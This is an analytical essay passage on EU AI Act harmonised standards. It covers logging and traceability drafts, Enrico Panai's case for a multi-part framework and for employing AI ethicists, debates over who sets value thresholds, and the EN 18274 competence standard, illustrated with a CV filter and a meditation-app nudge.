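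A list of reviewers also can't show whether the second person looked at the images or just agreed with the first. Part 3, on human oversight, may deal with this. The contents page published by DIN lists clauses on preventing a system from releasing unreviewed identifications and on reviewers' independence and competence. For AI systems in general, it lists clauses on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and on functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. A provider of biometric software would need both parts to make the review meaningful.

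### The standards behind the logging draft

A provider can't apply Part 1 by itself. The draft has three "normative references", which are other standards whose content partly or wholly counts as requirements of this one:

- **prEN 18228** on risk management, from which the draft takes its definitions of harm and hazard. It went to the enquiry in May 2026.
- **EN 18286** on quality management, which supplies the basic definition of traceability. The draft cites it in its pre-adoption form.
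- **ISO/IEC 24970** on AI system logging, an international standard that SC 42 is developing in parallel with JTC 21.

For the CV-screening software, the provider would start with the risk standard and identify a hazardous situation, such as the software rejecting qualified applicants from one group. It would use Part 1 to decide how much traceability the situation needs and which events to record. ISO/IEC 24970 would then help with the technical design. The version released for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sorts the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Its examples of automated monitoring include detecting unwanted bias and model drift, a gradual change in how well a model fits the data it receives. It also covers what each entry should contain and who may read it. Under the quality management system, named staff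 would be responsible for keeping all this up to date.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, calls this division of labour deliberate. SC 42 develops the technical specification, and JTC 21 fits it into EU law and adds the annex that links it to the Act. This arrangement saves Europe from writing a second technical standard, but it also limits what Panai's group controls. Another JTC 21 working group, WG 3, is responsible for ISO/IEC 24970, which ETUC expected to support Article 12 at least in part, if the Commission approves it.

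The references also make the standards' timetables depend on each other. Under CEN-CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, a harmonised standard in development may refer to another draft only if both are at exactly the same stage and go to the enquiry or formal vote together. The risk and logging drafts entered the enquiry in the same month. If national bodies reject the risk draft, the logging standard may have to wait for it. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith, but was still unpublished in July.

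ISO/IEC 24970 states in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that logging adds costs and can slow a system down. A provider could follow every clause of the standard and still find, after an incident, that it had not recorded something it needed.

### Panai's case for separate parts

Panai defends the five-part design in a StandICT.eu text about a fellowship that supports his work as convenor. He says harmonised standards would give small European firms a single route to compliance instead of costly legal assessments in each member state. Because the Commission could cite each part separately, a company with a narrow AI application could show conformity with "the one or two relevant parts" and ignore requirements that do not apply to it. In his view, this would keep assessment costs in proportion to the product's risk.

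The text supports a funding application and appears under a heading about societal, economic and technological impacts, where an applicant has more reason to describe benefits than drawbacks. Panai gives no cost figures, so his claims about savings are predictions.

The claim about one or two parts is hard to reconcile with Article 8, which requires every high-risk system to meet all the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) counts the subjects of all five parts among those requirements. Even a five-person company that sells only a CV filter has a high-risk product, because Annex III lists recruitment, and it would need all five parts or other evidence for those it left out. If it sold a spelling checker instead, it would need none of them. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the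 Act places no regulatory burden on minimal-risk systems.

As Panai could point out, Article 8 lets providers take a system's intended purpose into account, so the CV filter's provider can skip the biometric clauses in Parts 1 and 3. But it could also skip those clauses in a single document. His claim holds for a firm that wants to use a standard for one requirement and already has its own evidence for the others.

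A better argument for separate parts is that a delay to one need not hold up the rest. The Commission could cite the logging standard in 2027 while experts were still debating how to measure robustness, and JTC 21 could later revise one part without reopening the other four. So far, logging has benefited. A joint draft on accuracy and robustness was almost ready for the Commission in February 2026, but six months later DIN was opening new projects for them.

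Bisconti Lucidi has argued nearly the opposite on behalf of small firms. In earlier entries on his StandICT.eu page, he wrote that having to meet multiple requirements from multiple standards was a main barrier to adoption, and that the framework would simplify compliance by providing a "single reference point". His entries also come from a funding record and contain no figures. For high-risk products, his argument seems stronger, since a small firm will have to read everything anyway and five documents with shared references are harder to follow than one. The purchase price is a lesser problem. DIN sells the Part 3 draft from €105.20, and at that rate the five parts and the three standards behind Part 1 would cost about €840.

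Panai also argues that the framework makes accountability "enforceable rather than aspirational", because logs create a trail to audit and everyone can use the same benchmark. An authority that suspects a CV filter of discrimination will struggle to prove it without records. But the duty to have logs comes from Article 12, and authorities can enforce it without a standard. The standard adds prior agreement on what a sufficient log contains, so that the provider and the authority don't have to argue about it after the harm. Panai includes civil society organisations among the beneficiaries, but they would gain less than regulators. They could buy the standard and learn what a provider ought to record, but they would have no general right to see the logs. VDE notes that the ISO/IEC draft allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality and secure storage.

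## What standards leave open and what an AI ethicist is for

Panai doesn't believe that complete logs, or full compliance with the Act, would make a system ethically acceptable. In *Running faster with Enrico Panai*, Byford and Panai (2025) discuss how most companies Panai met when he started out as an AI ethicist treated ethics and compliance as the same thing. Panai disagrees, because a company can obey the law, follow every relevant standard and still do something unacceptable. He says he began working on standards so he would know what he was talking about when he told companies this.

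He makes his case for employing ethicists in pieces, across interviews, funding texts and a seminar abstract. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Standards turn broad legal duties into requirements that a company can follow and an inspector can check.
2. AI leaves uncertainties that no standard can settle in advance.
3. Ethical analysis reduces those uncertainties.
4. Organisations therefore need people who are competent in ethical analysis.

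### Words that no single number can replace

Panai says the ethics in the AI Act is in its adjectives and adverbs. When a law calls for something "acceptable" or "sufficient", he thinks a board of competent people has to set the threshold, and that there will never be a universal number for it. The provider of the CV filter, for example, may record every ranking and declare that the software wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants. That rate might be acceptable if a recruiter rereads the rejected CVs, but not if the rejection is final.

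Tartaro makes a similar point at length in his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*. Panai co-supervised the thesis at Sassari with Massimo Dell'Utri, but its conclusions are Tartaro's own. Tartaro examines three requirements for high-risk systems: the remaining risk must be "acceptable", accuracy must be "appropriate" and human oversight must be "commensurate" with the risks. He argues that these words are vague in the same way as "hot", since people may disagree about whether 27°C is hot. He argues that they are also contestable, meaning that people with different values can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the word applies.

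He contrasts this with finger paint, for which the European toy safety standard limits climbazole, a preservative, to 0.2%, and toxicologists have shared methods for working out a safe level. Research on melanoma has found a diagnostic error rate of 13.6%, so a standard could in theory require diagnostic AI to miss fewer cases than that. But this assumes society should allow such a system as soon as it does better than current practice. Someone else might demand a much lower rate, since one faulty product could repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

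Tartaro writes that standards "currently do not, and arguably cannot" make such value judgements. The second claim is hard to defend. He accepts that makers of medical devices also have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that they can do so because they have established clinical methods and broad agreement on the trade-offs. AI could develop both too, at least in some fields. The limit for finger paint also rests on a value judgement, about how much risk a child may run, but hardly anyone disputes it. Panai's claim is easier to defend because it rules out only a *universal* number, and a standard for one well-studied use could still set its own.

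Even an exact number can mislead. Tartaro describes a court case about EU cigarette law, which relied on ISO standards for measuring emissions with a smoking machine. The machine leaves the small holes in the filter open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips. Health groups presented evidence that real emissions were up to 20 times higher than the machine recorded. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 without examining whether the method was sound.

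### What ethical analysis can reduce

In his abstract for a Malta seminar, in the University of Malta's *The Ethics and Politics of AI* (2025), Panai calls AI ethics "a crucial tool" for reducing the uncertainties that AI introduces. Whether that is true depends on the kind of uncertainty. An ethicist can't work out how often the CV filter rejects good applicants who took a career break; engineers have to test that. But an ethicist may be the one who notices that career breaks matter because they are more common among women, and who gets the test done.

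When people disagree about values, analysis can show them exactly what they disagree about without ending the disagreement. It may even leave a manager less certain than before, which can be good if the manager was too confident, but does not reduce uncertainty. The third step of Panai's argument is most convincing as the narrower claim that ethical analysis makes clear what an organisation is deciding and on what grounds.

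Tartaro proposes a way to put those grounds on record. He would amend the Act to make providers write an "AI Act Compliance Case", modelled on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. The CV filter's provider would have to:

- describe the decision, such as which error rate to accept, and the alternatives it considered
- name the values involved and any conflicts between them
- present its evidence, including the gaps
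- justify the trade-off it made

Standards would then set out how to build and support the argument, and the provider would remain responsible for the conclusion. Tartaro suggests that specialist professionals could help, which fits Panai's case for ethicists. He also admits that authorities would need far more time to judge an argument than to check a specification.

### Who should decide about fundamental rights

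Many critics think standards bodies have no right to settle questions about fundamental rights. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell describe harmonised standards and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, as long-established tools for product safety. The AI Act also uses them to protect fundamental rights. The legal scholar Ho-Dac (2023) pointed out that neither the original proposal for the Act nor the draft standardisation request explained how standards should relate to fundamental rights.

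According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, the EU's system for product law was designed to keep political decisions with EU institutions and leave "purely technical" ones to standards bodies. But deciding how many qualified applicants a filter may wrongly reject is at least partly political. Tartaro adds that industry dominates the standards bodies, while civil society groups often lack the money and technical knowledge to take part and usually have no vote.

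Defenders of the system often reply that harmonised standards are voluntary, which Panai calls "a relatively weak argument" in his Malta abstract. He gives no reasons there, but one follows from his claim that standards will spare small firms costly legal assessments. If the alternative is that expensive, a small firm has little real choice but to follow the standards. Voluntariness also benefits only providers, since a job applicant rejected by software never chose the standard behind it.

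Better replies concern who takes part and who checks the result. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026) announced that the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights would contribute research and expertise to JTC 21. The agency's help should improve the drafts, but the agreement came in January 2026, months after the extended deadline for the standards had passed. According to ETUC, the Commission has also confirmed that it will assess each requested standard before the enquiry begins. That involves a public institution earlier, but officials who compare a draft with the Act will find only the word "acceptable" in the Act, with no threshold.

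The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the Commission write common specifications to cover the rights concerns that harmonised standards miss, and that a new benchmarking institute take up questions JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. The Commission has a stronger public mandate than JTC 21, but it would have to work with the same limited evidence.

Panai's boards would move these decisions from the standards bodies to each organisation. But a provider that profits from selling a CV filter has a reason to judge the filter's error rate acceptable. Tartaro expects the problem of legitimacy to reappear when providers or outside assessors make value judgements during conformity assessment, often in confidence. Ethical competence within the company may improve those judgements, but it gives rejected applicants no say in them.

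### Soft ethics and running faster

Floridi distinguishes hard ethics, which people use to make or change the law, from soft ethics, which concerns what they ought to do beyond what existing law requires. An employer practises soft ethics if, for example, it gives rejected applicants a second review that no law requires. Much of Panai's advice to companies is soft ethics.

Panai gives companies largely commercial reasons to work with an ethicist. He says a good ethicist helps a company stay on target, "run faster" and earn more, although companies tend to see ethicists as a cost and as slowing innovation. He compares ethics to a psychologist who makes an archer more precise by helping the archer stay calm. He says ethicists who slow a company down may not be using their knowledge well.

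This is plausible when an ethicist catches a fault early, since it is cheaper to redesign a CV filter before launch than after a discrimination claim. But Panai offers analogies rather than figures, and he sells ethics advice. The claim also can't be true in every case. Soft ethics matters most when an unfair practice is lawful, profitable and unlikely to come to light, and a company that gives up such a practice will usually lose money.

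### The standard for AI ethicists

Panai argues on StandICT.eu that organisations hesitate over AI ethics partly because AI ethicists have no standard set of competences. JTC 21 has now written one through a WG 4 project. Panai co-chaired the project, according to his Malta biography, but the text is the committee's work.

CEN's draft standard prEN 18274, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), finished its enquiry in December 2025. CEN and CENELEC have since adopted it as EN 18274:2026. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), shows the standard as valid in Estonia from 17 August 2026 and lists no related EU directive or regulation. The standard therefore gives no presumption of conformity, and the AI Act doesn't oblige anyone to hire an ethicist. The scope barely changed between draft and adoption, though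 the committee may have revised the detailed provisions.

The draft sorts eleven competences into two groups:

| Governance | AI system life cycle |
|---|---|
| Awareness, education and training | Implementing AI ethics |
| Stakeholder management | Ethical and societal impact assessment |
| Distinguishing ethical and legal concerns | Ethics-based auditing |
| Communication | Documentation and process quality |
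| Resource management | Ethical reasoning |
| | Ethical mediation |

For each competence, the drafters list the intended outcomes and the knowledge and skills required. Under stakeholder management, for example, an ethicist should know which organisations represent consumers, workers and children, and be able to negotiate for ethical objectives. Ethicists must show their knowledge through both qualifications and experience. They may be employees or outsiders, which matters to a five-person company that cannot afford a full-time ethicist.

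The drafters describe ethicists as "primarily" advisers "rather than judges". An internal committee must carry out any moral deliberation, and the organisation's leaders and "relevant stakeholders" take the final decision. The ethicist's contract must guarantee the independence the job requires.

Panai had said much the same to Byford in January 2025, eight months before the draft came out. He argued that studying philosophy doesn't make his moral judgement better than anyone else's, and that an ethicist who gives a verdict will start defending it and stop listening. His views may well have shaped the draft, although other experts could have reached them independently. His argument is a good reason not to let ethicists decide alone, but the drafters also expect ethicists to weigh options and make recommendations, which requires judgement.

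### A lawful nudge that management wants to keep

Suppose a meditation app uses AI to predict when each user is most tired, and offers its €60 annual upgrade at that moment. Of 200,000 users, 4% buy the upgrade, compared with 1% when the offer appears at a random time. The nudge brings in 6,000 extra sales, worth €360,000. Many of those buyers write in the next morning that they regret it. The company's lawyers conclude that the nudge is lawful, and management wants to keep it.

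Under the draft, the ethicist would first separate the legal question from the ethical problem, which is that the offer works because users are too tired to think about it. The ethicist would then compare alternatives, such as showing the offer at midday or refunding anyone who asks within a week, and mediate between the marketing and support teams. If the internal committee then recommended dropping the nudge, Panai would have his own reason to agree. He told Byford that his one principle is that no system should steal even a second of someone's life, and users of this one spend time filling in refund forms.

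Management can still refuse. The ethicist could try to show that the ethical choice also makes financial sense, and would succeed if refunds and cancellations cost more than €360,000. If they cost €50,000, the ethicist has only the moral argument left, and the draft does not oblige management to accept it.

The ethicist couldn't warn users either. The drafters say that ethicists "shall" keep the company's information strictly confidential but only "should" protect whistle-blowers. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Whistle-blowing laws would probably not help much, since they mainly protect people who report breaches of the law.

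Panai defends discretion by comparing the ethicist to a psychologist, who doesn't discuss a patient's problems outside the room. The comparison fits badly here because the company is the client, but the tired users bear the harm and are the patients in the terms of Panai's own Code. In many countries, even a psychologist may break confidence when a client endangers someone else. A modest remedy would be to make management answer the committee in writing and let the ethicist take a rejected recommendation to the company's board. The ethicist would remain an adviser, but management could no longer quietly ignore the advice.

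### Other standards the ethicist could use

An annex to the draft discusses two documents from SC 42. ISO/IEC TR 24368 (2022) is an overview of ethical and societal concerns. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so the ethicist could use it to name the problem with the nudge but not to forbid the nudge. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. If the company had done such an assessment before launch, it might have thought about tired users. Panai takes part in SC 42's trustworthiness group, but neither his Malta biography nor his project lists on StandICT.eu credit him with either document.

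His part in the work on nudging is clearer, since he chaired the JTC 21 project on it. The original proposal, BSI's *AI-enhanced Nudging*, covered definitions, concepts and guidelines. Genorma's *AI-enhanced nudging* reproduces the proposal's warning, in Floridi's terms, that such nudges are difficult to regulate by "hard law or hard ethics". It also records that JTC 21 deleted the project in October 2022.

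A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25029, has since taken up nudging again, and WG 4 shares the work with SC 42's trustworthiness group. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* is now meant to include requirements as well as guidelines for designing responsible nudges. The German comment period on the European version closed on 3 September 2026. The meditation company's ethicist could cite the finished standard, but management could choose not to follow it, since EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no EU law in connection with the draft.

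WG 4 is also working on impact assessment for fundamental rights, which would be more useful for the CV filter. AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights* listed the project as pre-draft in October 2024. Panai's most recent StandICT.eu text still gives it only a project number, while several of the group's other projects have draft numbers. He lists it among his group's work but doesn't say that he leads it.

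### Ethics-washing and the terms of entry

Panai suspects a company of ethics-washing, or using ethics for show, if it promises transparency but employs nobody who understands what transparency means for its systems. He quotes one of his doctoral students, who adapted a line from Kant to say that ethicists without procedures are blind and procedures without ethicists are "mere intellectual play". Competent staff would help a well-meaning company that doesn't know what to do, but they wouldn't fix an insincere one. The meditation company could advertise its certified ethicist while rejecting every recommendation, and the certificate would make the advertisement more convincing. Outsiders would learn more if the company published how many recommendations it received and how many it accepted.

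The drafters intend the standard to be the basis for a certification scheme, so they would help decide who can be certified. Panai co-chaired the project, convenes the group responsible for it, heads an association of AI ethicists and runs an ethics consultancy. Someone in that position could favour people with a similar background or keep out competitors, though there is no sign that he has done so.

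The drafters say they chose the competences with the help of companies, government agencies, NGOs and consumer associations. National standards bodies also gave their views at the enquiry, and organisations keep "complete discretion" over what their ethicists do. Since no law refers to the standard, people without a certificate can still call themselves AI ethicists. These answers are good for now but would be much weaker if public authorities began requiring the certificate in tenders.

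The standard could also prove too lenient. The draft sets no levels of proficiency, so each certifier would have to decide how much knowledge is enough. Clark (2024), in *Good discussion paper on the Role and Expertise of AI Ethicists*, wants a stricter test. He was reviewing a study of LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements by Mariangela Zoe Cocchiaro and her colleagues, who proposed ten areas of knowledge, including moral theory, AI systems, law and teaching. Cocchiaro also worked on Panai's risk tool. Clark calls the field "a mess" and says that many self-appointed ethicists know little about the technology or about how businesses work. He bases this largely on his own experience, but it matches Panai's complaint that companies couldn't tell professionals from activists.

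One certificate for all eleven competences may not solve that problem. Ratti (2025) argues in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that the field contains three kinds of work, which have different goals and need different skills. Someone good at auditing CV filters may be bad at settling a dispute between marketing and support. Employers would learn more from separate certificates for auditing, mediation and training.
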